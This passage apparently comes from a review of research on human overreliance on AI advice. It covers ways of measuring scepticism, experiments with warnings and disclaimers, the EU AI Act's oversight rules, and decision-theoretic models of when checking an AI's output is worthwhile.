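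Even the readers in that experiment who had read many mammograms also had little experience of working with AI. More practice could teach readers which cancers the system tends to miss, giving them a reason to distrust some unmarked images more than others. It could equally teach them that an unmarked image is almost always normal. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the experiment, worries about the second outcome. She argues that radiologists who are used to a system performing well might not notice when a software update makes it worse, so she recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of local cases.

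## How can scepticism be measured, and does it change what people do?

Scepticism is harder to record than reliance or verification because a person can doubt an output without doing anything differently. Blanchard and colleagues found that most interventions in the studies they reviewed aim to make people more sceptical or get them to check the output, but that researchers usually recorded only reliance. When people relied less on the system, researchers often inferred that scepticism had risen.

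Scepticism can't safely be inferred from whether people check advice, because they can check it without doubting it, or doubt it without being able to check. Blanchard and colleagues classify two studies as examining scepticism, but the outcomes they list for both are behavioural. They list disagreement with the AI and accuracy for Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on nutrition decisions, and accuracy and how deeply people searched for Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment on car shopping.

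### Four ways to measure doubt

| Measure | What it captures | Could asking create the doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| General trust scale | A standing attitude to the system | Hardly, if people answer after the task |
| Rating of how likely this answer is to be wrong | Doubt about one output | Yes, if people answer before deciding |
| "Needs checking" flag | Doubt about one output, mixed with how much an error would matter | Somewhat, because the flag is a constant reminder |
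| Thinking aloud | Any doubt about one output that the person voices | Less, because nobody mentions errors, though talking may make people more careful |

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which has 12 statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is reliable". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested this scale and a three-item version. In one study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had previously worked well or badly. They reported much more trust in the systems that had worked well, and people who reported more trust were more likely to say they would follow the system's recommendations.

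However, these people had only read about the systems, and intending to follow advice in general is different from deciding whether to follow one piece of it. A doctor can think highly of an alert system and still suspect that one of its alerts is wrong. The statements about suspicion and those about confidence also formed two separate groups in the statistical analysis. Averaging the two groups into one score can therefore hide the difference between someone with no strong view of a system and someone who finds it reliable but stays suspicious of it.

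McGrath and colleagues note that answering 12 questions interrupts people's work with a system and may influence it, so researchers usually wait until the end of a task to ask them. They designed the three-question short version for repeated use. It interrupts people less, but its questions are still about the system as a whole.

Having people rate each answer comes closer to measuring scepticism as defined here than a trust scale does, because a trust scale can't separate general suspicion from the ability to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a person rates the chance that each of 20 answers is wrong, and the ratings average 40% for the wrong answers and 15% for the right ones. The 25-point gap measures how well the person distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. If a warning raises the averages to 60% and 35%, the person has become more suspicious but no better at telling which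 answers are wrong, because the gap is still 25 points.

Asking people whether they doubt an AI's answer suggests to them that it might be wrong. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* (2025), collected questionnaire items that could help measure how actively people think while using decision support. They propose that decision-makers could also use such a scale as a checklist, to make sure they consider alternatives. That might help on a hospital ward, but in an experiment the same effect would mean that the measure had changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

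Asking people whether they doubt an AI's answer may prompt them to check it. Researchers could measure this effect by asking a random half of the participants and comparing how often the two halves check. They could also ask after the decision, but someone who has found an error by then may report having doubted the answer all along.

One questionnaire that Fischer and Schraffenberger discuss includes the statements "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" and "I checked the AI suggestions for errors". The first is about scepticism and the second is about verification. A researcher who adds the answers into one score can't tell whether a person doubted the suggestions without checking them or the reverse.

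A "needs checking" flag would fit more naturally into ordinary work, since a doctor could mark an alert and move on. But people would probably flag a possibly lethal dose even if they were 99% sure it was right, and leave a doubtful alert about a mild side effect unmarked. Asking them to also rate how likely the answer is to be wrong would help separate doubt from caution.

Thinking aloud lets people voice doubts unprompted. If a radiologist says "that can't be right" before going back to the image, the doubt evidently came before the check. Silence is harder to interpret, because people don't voice every thought. Someone also has to transcribe and classify the recordings, which limits the size of a study.

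### Less trust, but much the same influence

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured trust and reliance separately in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read either an unrelated article or a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT had written most of the text. Some readers first saw a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes make false claims. Others saw only ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", after the article.

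Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics, followed by eight about their trust in AI-generated information. The trust questions came last, so they could not influence the answers about economics.

The passage lowered trust in AI but did not measurably reduce the article's influence. The data were about 5.7 times as likely if the passage had no effect on people's agreement with the economic statements as if it had one. The short disclaimer did not significantly change trust or agreement.

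In the second experiment, 620 people read a new article containing invented experts and statistics, and the warning passage was longer, at 301 words. The warning again lowered trust. Its effect on agreement was in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.071), and the data were only 1.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The first experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that general distrust did not reduce the article's influence, but the second does not rule out a small effect.

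A third group in the second experiment read the article and then a 77-word correction, which described some of the article's arguments as misleading and listed criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement significantly, but not significantly more than the general passage did. People who saw both the passage and the correction agreed less than those who saw either alone, and their answers did not differ measurably from those of people who had never read the article.

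Spearing and colleagues suggest that the readers who had seen only the passage distrusted AI but knew too little economics to find the flaws in the argument. This is plausible, since the experiment gave them nothing to check the article against. But the trust questions were about AI-generated content in general, and nobody asked the readers whether they thought this article was wrong. They may have doubted the article and been influenced anyway, or they may have become warier of AI without doubting this article.

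### A warning to medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. After reading it, they could change their answer. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw the disclaimer, displayed prominently.

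Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Students also rarely took the advice even without the warning, so there was little room to reduce advice-taking.

Kıyak and colleagues infer from the low rate that the students already gave ChatGPT little credibility. Blanchard and colleagues criticise this kind of inference because it works backwards from behaviour to attitude. The students may have thought ChatGPT quite credible but preferred to keep an answer they had just committed to.

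Kıyak and colleagues also compare the students' weight of advice, 0.15, with an average of 0.30 from an earlier meta-analysis, and conclude that the students gave ChatGPT's advice too little weight. But with only two diagnoses, the average weight is the share of answers that changed. If the earlier experiments mostly used numerical estimates, the two figures are not directly comparable.

The researchers also designed every case to fit both diagnoses. Keeping the first answer was therefore as defensible as changing it, so the experiment measures willingness to take advice, not overreliance. The warning may have made students more willing to argue with the AI's advice without making them less likely to take it. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference may be due to chance (p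 = 0.059).

Longer training does not necessarily protect people from wrong advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. Since all the physicians had done the programme, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The difference in scores also combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones.

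### Information about errors and responsibility

*Check the box!*, the experiment on personnel selection, recorded what people looked at as well as what they decided. For each of two jobs, its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening pages about the applicants' backgrounds.

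All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment and that they were responsible for the decision.

| | Basic instructions | Errors | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
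| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Giving people information about errors increased some kinds of checking, but reminding them of their responsibility did not significantly increase any. Of the 18 measures of checking (time, clicks and pages at three levels of detail, for two jobs), four differed significantly between the group given information about errors and the group given basic instructions. The group given information about errors also spent less time on the main background pages for both jobs, so the information partly moved their attention elsewhere.

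None of this measurably improved their choices. Three of the four significant differences concerned transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where the planted errors could not be found. Across all participants, those who opened more background pages chose better applicants, but this may reflect how diligent they were generally, as with the students who chose to open the drug reference. Most participants also picked four or five suitable applicants whatever they had read, which left little room for improvement.

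The information about errors was general and did not mention which applicants or qualifications the dashboard tended to misjudge. It also included an instruction to check, so the extra checking may reflect obedience more than doubt. The responsibility text also included an instruction to verify, so obedience explains the extra checking less fully, although that instruction was less explicit about what to look at.

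The question the researchers used to confirm that the error information had worked does not settle this. It asked participants how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they were aware that errors might occur. The error group averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the other groups 3.00. Someone who was well aware of possible errors but didn't check would have had to disagree, so the question measures awareness and checking together.

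The error group also rated the quality of their own decisions more highly. Two of the four statements in that rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. The higher score may therefore at least partly reflect participants saying again that they had checked.

### Telling people where a system fails

More specific information about when an AI fails did change people's decisions in one of the experiments in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers recruited 225 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, classify satellite images or identify birds. In each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both its answers and warnings about the types of case it often got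 wrong.

Each worker judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases of one difficult type, and one of five cases of another. The warnings appeared on the ten difficult cases and gave either the AI's accuracy for that type or how often it confused two categories.

If specific information helps people catch errors, workers who saw the warnings should have done better on the ten difficult cases than those who saw only the AI's answers. They did so on one of the six difficult types, a pair of similar woodpeckers. Workers could tell these birds apart without the AI, did worse when they saw its answers, and recovered when they also saw the warning. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the experiments as showing better error verification in all three areas, which overstates the result. Cabrera and colleagues did not record whether workers checked the AI's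 answers. They tried to use response times instead, but this failed because online workers often take breaks mid-task.

The hotel reviews illustrate why a specific warning may not be enough. On one difficult type, reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time. Each review was either genuine or fake, so workers who believed the warning could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the AI's answer. Yet workers who saw the warning did no better on these reviews than those who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues think the warned workers did not know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Workers without the AI were right on only about 56% of reviews, so the warned workers could not rely much on their own reading.

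Trust ratings did not change in any of the three tasks, even though the warning about woodpeckers changed what people did. People could easily doubt the AI about woodpeckers without lowering their general trust rating, particularly when it was right about most other birds. Similarly, in the life-support task, trust recovered after an early failure while checking stayed high. Spearing and colleagues found the opposite, with trust falling but behaviour hardly changing.

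These experiments do not establish that specific warnings work better than general ones, because they used different tasks, people and outcomes, although Blanchard and colleagues call specific warnings more promising. The closest to a direct comparison is the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which a correction aimed at the article did not differ significantly from a general passage about AI. That correction also told people that a particular text was misleading, which a hospital cannot tell its doctors about an alert that nobody has checked yet. A fairer test would give one group a general warning and another a list of the system's known weaknesses, with the same cases and the same evidence to consult.

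### Checking without distrust

How often people check an AI's answers may not be a good measure of how much they distrust it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that frequent chatbot users check answers as a matter of routine, whether or not they trust the chatbot. The evidence is a survey of 153 people from technology-oriented online communities, most of them students and two-thirds of them daily users.

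The survey measured trust with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and verification with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it", both on a five-point scale. About 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Pyae therefore rules out a moderate or strong tendency for people who trust chatbots more to check less, but not a weak one.

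The near-zero correlation is also fragile, and a weak negative relationship seems at least as likely as none. Five people gave the same answer to all ten scaled questions. Such answers push the correlation up, because someone who strongly agrees with everything counts as both very trusting and very careful. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12, or −0.15 when calculated from ranks (p = 0.06). Single-question measures are also noisy, which usually makes correlations look weaker than they are. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6, for example, the −0.12 would correspond to about −0.20 between the underlying attitude and habit.

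Both measures are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how often they check, especially in a survey about overseeing chatbots. The correlation also compares different people, so even if trusting users check as much as distrustful ones, each user may still check more when they doubt a particular answer.

Other answers in the survey suggest that they do something like this. When Pyae asked which outputs people always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. In written comments, users described doubts about particular kinds of failure, and mathematical errors were among the most common. These people may trust a chatbot in general and still be sceptical about its arithmetic. The survey is therefore better evidence that people check without general distrust than that they check without doubt. Showing that they check without doubt would require asking about individual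 answers.

Still, the survey is a good reason not to count checking as a sign of distrust. Otherwise, the pharmacist who checks every tenth alert because of a rule would get the same low trust score as a colleague who checks because the system has been wrong all week. The two would probably behave differently if the rule were dropped, so a hospital trying to predict this would need to ask separately about trust, doubt and routine.

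### Awareness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act refers to automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and some medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output.

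This requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the same dates.

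People can know they are prone to automation bias without doubting or checking a particular output. A doctor who has just finished a course on the subject may still accept the next false alert without checking it. The most direct evidence on this awareness comes from Skitka's flight experiment, in which explaining omission and commission errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Similarly, a recruiter who learned about automation bias might question a high rating but never look for good applicants whom the system had ranked too low.

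Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the requirement for falling on the provider, because the bias arises where people use the system, under conditions the provider doesn't control, such as workload. They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, which is often unknown.

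*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats overseers' awareness of automation bias as one requirement of effective oversight under the Act. A questionnaire could establish whether overseers know what automation bias is, but an overseer who answers every question correctly could still never consult the evidence. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, a regulator would also need to observe how overseers handle cases with known errors and whether they consult the evidence before deciding.

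Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, which may be more useful for this purpose. A provider could partly meet this requirement with descriptions like those Cabrera and colleagues tested, which would give overseers a reason to doubt particular outputs. The hotel review results suggest that overseers would also need a way to work out the right answer.

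## When is relying without checking a mistake?

Most of the experiments described so far count following wrong advice as a failure. But a doctor who checked every alert would have less time for patients, and if nearly all the alerts were right, most of the checks would change nothing. A sensible policy might therefore leave some alerts unchecked, even if the doctor occasionally followed a wrong one as a result.

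*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents this objection as a formal model. A person either accepts the AI's answer or works out the case alone, which takes effort. If they would be only slightly more accurate alone, accepting the answer is the better choice because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. The paper calls this overreliance, although the person is acting rationally.

### How much monitoring is enough?

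In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had mostly inferred complacency from missed faults. Someone with several things to watch will miss some faults even if they divide their attention as well as possible. For example, an operator who sensibly checks a dial every five minutes can miss a fault that lasts two minutes. To show complacency, a researcher must first establish how much monitoring would be best. Without that standard, the researcher blames operators for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as Moray and Inagaki wrote (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

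In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated such a standard for a flight simulation. Participants steered an aircraft, managed its fuel and watched four engine gauges, whose faults an automated system usually corrected. Those whose automation was consistently reliable looked at the gauges less and missed more of the automation's failures, which looks like complacency. By the model's standard, they also divided their attention less efficiently than the other participants. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency.

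The best strategy in the model was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, whether the automation corrected 87.5% of faults or 56.25%. This result follows largely from how the model counts losses. The three tasks were equally important, so missing every automation failure produces the same total loss whether there are many failures or few. Each missed failure therefore adds a larger loss when failures are rare, which cancels the reason to look less often. If every failure did the same amount of harm, people with more reliable automation should look less often.

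The Berlin control-room experiments also had a standard, because the researchers knew which readings a person had to check to be certain of each diagnosis. But reaching that certainty can take more effort than it is worth.

### A rule for when to check

A simple rule compares the expected loss from accepting advice unchecked with the expected loss from checking it first. The values below are invented for a prescribing alert, with harms converted into minutes of a doctor's time to make them comparable with the time spent checking.

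| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 1% or 10% |
| d | Chance that a check reveals wrong advice | 80% |
| L | Loss avoided when a check reveals wrong advice | 400 |
| c | Cost of checking | 1 or 20 |
| f | Chance that a check overturns right advice | 0.5% |
| M | Loss from overturning right advice | 400 |

A doctor who accepts the advice unchecked has an expected loss of p·L. One who checks pays c, still loses L if the advice is wrong and the check fails to reveal it, and loses M if the check overturns right advice. The total is c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M. Checking has the lower expected loss when:

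p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

| Check | Error rate | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, such as opening a drug reference | 1% | 3.2 | 3.0 | Yes, barely |
| Cheap | 10% | 32 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Costly, such as tracing old records | 1% | 3.2 | 22.0 | No |
| Costly | 10% | 32 | 21.8 | Yes |

The break-even error rate is (c + f·M) ÷ (d·L + f·M), which is about 0.9% for the easier check and 6.8% for the harder one. Making a check easier can therefore matter as much as making the system more accurate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, also treats the cost of checking as the main limit on where a tool is worth using. Checking a figure the system copied from a document takes little time, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it.

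People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error became more noticeable. In these experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they changed that balance.

The last term of the rule, the harm from overturning right advice, is easy to forget. If a hurried doctor overturned 1% of right advice instead of 0.5%, even a check that took no time or effort would do more harm than good at an error rate of 1%. Wrongly overriding an alert could also expose the patient to a dangerous drug, which may be worse than going without a useful one. If M, the loss from overturning right advice, were ten times L, the quick check would no longer be worthwhile at an error rate of 1%, though it still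 would be at 10%.

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, about half of the alerts were false, because the system was wrong for three of the six patients each student treated with alerts on. At that rate, checking the drug reference was clearly worthwhile. But the students knew only that alerts were occasionally wrong, and if a student took this to mean once in a hundred, the expected benefit of checking would roughly equal the effort. Students who didn't check were still ignoring the instruction to do so, whether or not skipping the check was a mistake given what they believed.

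### Why better systems can make sensible people look biased

The rule treats checking as all or nothing, but people also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this decision and predicts that, as a system improves, well-calibrated workers will let through errors at the same rate as before because they spend less time checking. This holds until the system is so accurate that they should stop checking altogether.

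A simplified version shows why. Suppose each minute of checking costs w and catches a fixed share of the remaining errors, so that a fraction e^(−αs) is left after s minutes. The expected loss is w·s + p·L·e^(−αs), which is smallest when:

p·e^(−αs) = w ÷ (α·L)

The left side is the share of all cases in which wrong advice gets through. The right side does not contain p, so the best share is the same for a good system as for a mediocre one. If it is 1%, for example, a sensible person would produce these results:

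| System's error rate | Share of wrong advice accepted | Errors getting through, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

A researcher who defined overreliance as the share of wrong advice accepted would see it rise tenfold, even though the person behaved sensibly throughout. Comparing this rate between a good system and a poor one is therefore misleading unless the researcher also reports how many errors got through overall. When people check less, they have probably adapted to a better system if that number stays level, but they may trust the system too much if it rises. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that inducing too much trust makes work faster and worse, but it tests this on AI reviewers, so the prediction still needs testing on people.

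### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance can also produce contradictions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe human-AI teams that do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests people should have followed the AI more. Yet most errors in such experiments are cases where people followed wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

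Guo and colleagues judge whether people rely on AI appropriately by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. When the person's answer differs from the AI's, the ideal decision-maker chooses whichever is more likely to be right. A person overrelies if they accept the AI's answer in a larger share of these disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, and underrelies if they accept it in a smaller share.

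In an invented example, a doctor disagrees with a system on 100 yes-or-no questions, which fall into three types.

| Chance that the system is right | Cases | Ideal decision-maker accepts | Doctor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 4 |

Always following the system would give 64 right answers on average, and always ignoring it would give 36. The baseline is the higher score, 64, because anyone could achieve it without looking at the cases. The ideal decision-maker gets 76, so information about individual cases can add at most 12 right answers. The doctor gets 64, which is no better than the baseline.

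To find out why, Guo and colleagues introduce another ideal decision-maker, who must accept advice exactly as often as the real person did but can choose where. With 60 acceptances, this decision-maker takes all 40 cases of the first type and 20 of the second, and gets 72 right. The doctor's shortfall of 12 therefore has two parts:

- Reliance loss: (76 − 72) ÷ 12, or 33%, from accepting advice too rarely
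- Discrimination loss: (72 − 64) ÷ 12, or 67%, from accepting it in the wrong cases

The system is wrong in 36 of the 100 disagreements, and the ideal decision-maker accepts its advice in 20 of these. The usual formula gives an overreliance rate of 56% for the ideal decision-maker and 44% for the doctor, so the doctor would look less biased despite getting 12 more questions wrong.

### What the framework changed in earlier experiments

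Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admissions test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. People fell short of the ideal mostly because they misjudged which answers to accept, not because they accepted too many, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

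In Lai and Tan's experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In every condition, they would have done better by always following the AI, and even an ideal decision-maker who had the AI's answer gained little from also having a person's. That isn't surprising, because people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, according to Berger and colleagues. An experiment like this can show whether people defer to a better judge, but it can hardly show whether they can improve on that judge's answers.

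Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the case, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first came closer to the right amount of reliance (a lower reliance loss), but were no better at choosing when to rely (a slightly higher discrimination loss).

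The size of the discrimination losses is less certain. Nearly every case in these experiments was unique, so Guo and colleagues could not observe how often the AI was right in identical cases. Their main estimates use an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows the answer to each case, so they exaggerate how much real people could have achieved. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

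The framework also leaves out the time and effort that checking takes. A doctor who skips a 20-minute search through old records because it isn't worth the time may accept some wrong advice, and these errors count as discrimination loss. A researcher can use the framework to identify how a person's decisions fell short of the ideal, but would still need something like the cost rule to judge whether the person should have checked.

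### How readily should people accept advice?

How readily people should accept advice depends on who is more often right when they and the system disagree. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in 77% of cases. Out of every 100 cases, people disagreed with correct advice in about 21 and with wrong advice in about 13. Always accepting the advice would have settled about 21 of these 34 disagreements correctly. At the reported acceptance rates, people settled about 17.5 correctly.

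If both kinds of error are equally bad, signal detection theory gives the best acceptance tendency as:

c* = ln(W ÷ R) ÷ d′

Here R and W are the numbers of disagreements in which the advice is right and wrong, and d′ is the person's discrimination. With R = 21, W = 13 and d′ of about 0.4, the best tendency, c*, is about −1.2, which is a strong tendency to accept. People's actual tendency was about +0.6, which is a tendency to reject. Someone with the best tendency would accept about 92% of right advice and 84% of wrong advice. They would settle 21.4 disagreements correctly, barely more than the 21 they would get by accepting everything, because people who discriminate this poorly gain little by choosing which advice to accept. These figures are averages over very different tasks, so the best tendency for any one task could be quite different.

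If the person and the system are equally accurate, R and W are equal and the best tendency is neutral. If the person is more accurate, they should lean towards their own answer. A junior doctor should therefore accept more advice than a consultant using the same system. A higher overreliance rate among junior doctors is not enough to show that they are worse at judging advice.

A common alternative standard is to match reliance to accuracy. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, give the example of a system that is right 80% of the time, which the user should therefore follow in around 80% of cases. They point out that this may not help unless the user knows which 80% to follow. On yes-or-no questions, it can even make the user less accurate. Someone who followed a random 80% of the system's answers and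 reversed the rest would be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who always followed it.

### Overreliance as neglect of base rates

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose treating overreliance as base-rate neglect, a well-known error in which people judge how likely something is from the evidence in front of them and ignore how common it is. For a system that warns of a disease, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a patient with a warning has it:

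P(disease given a warning) = recall × base rate ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. If recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 10%, a warning is right 79% of the time on a ward where 30% of patients have the disease, but only 8% of the time on a ward where 1% have it. A doctor who took the 90% as the chance that a flagged patient was ill would greatly overestimate that chance on the second ward.

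The cost rule also requires this calculation, because p is the chance that this output is wrong, not the system's overall error rate. On the second ward, 92% of warnings are wrong, but only about 0.1% of the patients without a warning have the disease. Checking each warning is easy to justify, but checking each patient without one makes sense only if the check takes very little effort or a missed case is very harmful. People who rarely look for omission errors may therefore be acting more reasonably than people who accept false alarms without checking.

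Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest an interface that asks users to estimate the probability of the outcome before they see the system's advice. It then combines the estimate with the system's reliability and displays the result. Users can move a slider to see how changing their estimate affects the result. They stress that asking for a probability is different from asking how confident users are. Someone who learns that the evidence is weak may keep the same prediction and feel less confident in it, when they should move the prediction towards the base rate. Mikhaylova and colleagues have not yet tested whether the prototype reduces overreliance.

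Their account explains some unchecked acceptance well, and it applies even when nobody can yet tell whether a decision was right. But neglecting base rates can also cause underreliance, because someone who ignores how common a disease is will doubt too many warnings where it is very common. The account also doesn't cover a doctor who opens the drug reference and misreads it. The calculation can also go wrong if the doctor and the system both base their estimates on the same blood test, because combining the estimates would count the test twice.

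### Unknown error rates, other people's losses and professional duties

The cost rule requires an error rate, which users often don't know and can't learn without checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this problem with users who, for each task, work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn how reliable the AI actually is only by verifying, while unverified use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression. Users who stop checking because the AI seems reliable therefore lose their best way of noticing if it stops being reliable.

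Some checks are worth making to learn how often the system is wrong, even if they aren't worthwhile for the individual patient. It takes about 300 random checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and a software update could make those results obsolete. One doctor could hardly do that many checks, but a hospital could pool results from staff who follow a rule like the pharmacist's check of every tenth alert.

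The doctor also spends the time on the check, while the patient bears most of the loss. If a doctor gave the patient's losses only a tenth of their proper weight, L and M in the worked example would fall from 400 to 40. Of the three checks that were worth making, only the quick one at an error rate of 10% would still seem worthwhile. Skipping the other two would be rational for the doctor but a mistake by any standard that counts the patient's losses in full. However, checking can also take time away from other patients, and counting that would make a check harder to justify.

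A professional duty to check can override the calculation. Berger and colleagues note that experts, unlike algorithms, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and that society expects people to audit what AI systems produce. Such a duty makes sense partly because individual doctors can't estimate error rates well and don't bear the losses. A patient might also feel entitled to a doctor who has looked at the evidence, however unlikely an error is. But a hospital that requires a check without allowing time for it has designed the work poorly, and Moray and Inagaki warned against blaming operators for poor design.

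A policy that is sensible on average will still fail some patients. With a 20-minute check and an error rate of 1%, accepting the advice without checking is the better choice under the rule. Over 10,000 alerts, 100 would be wrong, and checking would catch 80 of them. But checking every alert would take 200,000 minutes and prevent harm equivalent to only 32,000 minutes, so accepting those 80 wrong alerts would not be a mistake by this standard.

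The average can also conceal cases the doctor could have recognised as risky. An overall error rate of 1% might consist of 0.5% for most patients and 10% for the one in twenty with poor kidney function. Checking would then be worthwhile for the second group. A doctor who knew about the higher risk but still skipped the check for those patients would be making a mistake, which a study that calculated only the average would miss.

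## How do estimates of overreliance change when the parts are separated?

A single rate of overreliance combines mistakes the advice caused with mistakes people would have made anyway. It also groups people who never checked the advice with people who checked it and missed the error. Separating these parts usually lowers the estimate, in some data by more than half. Separating them can also raise the estimate, because a count of wrong answers misses some of the harm caused by wrong advice.

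### The error rate as a sum over routes

When the advice is wrong, a person can reach the wrong answer without checking it, after a check that fails to reveal the error, or after finding the error and following the advice anyway. These routes don't overlap, so their shares add up to the error rate:

Error rate under wrong advice = (1 − v)·u + v·(1 − s)·m + v·s·k

| Symbol | Meaning, in cases where the advice is wrong |
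|---|---|
| v | Share of cases in which the person attempts to check the advice |
| s | Share of those checks that reveal the error |
| u | Share of unchecked cases that end in the wrong answer |
| m | Share of cases that end in the wrong answer after a check that missed the error |
| k | Share of cases that end in the wrong answer although the person found the error |

A doctor who never doubted the false alert and a doctor who doubted it but didn't open the reference both fall under u. Telling them apart would also require measuring doubt.

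The formula describes how people reached wrong answers, and some of them would have been wrong without any advice. To find the effect of the advice, a researcher subtracts the unaided error rate, b, for the same cases. Each route has its own baseline, because people probably leave different cases unchecked from the ones they look up:

Effect of the advice = (1 − v)·(u − bᵤ) + v·(1 − s)·(m − bₘ) + v·s·(k − bₖ)

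A control group that works without the system can provide an estimate of the overall b but not of its three parts, because people who receive no advice can't be sorted by whether they checked it. Asking people for an initial judgement before they see the advice provides the parts, because it shows whether they were already wrong in each case.

### The 40 cases again

In the earlier hypothetical example, a person received wrong advice on 40 yes-or-no questions. They gave up a right answer on ten, kept a wrong answer on 13 and corrected a wrong answer on two. Suppose a log and a recall probe also recorded how the person handled each piece of advice.

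| | Cases | Wrong before the advice | Wrong after the advice | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
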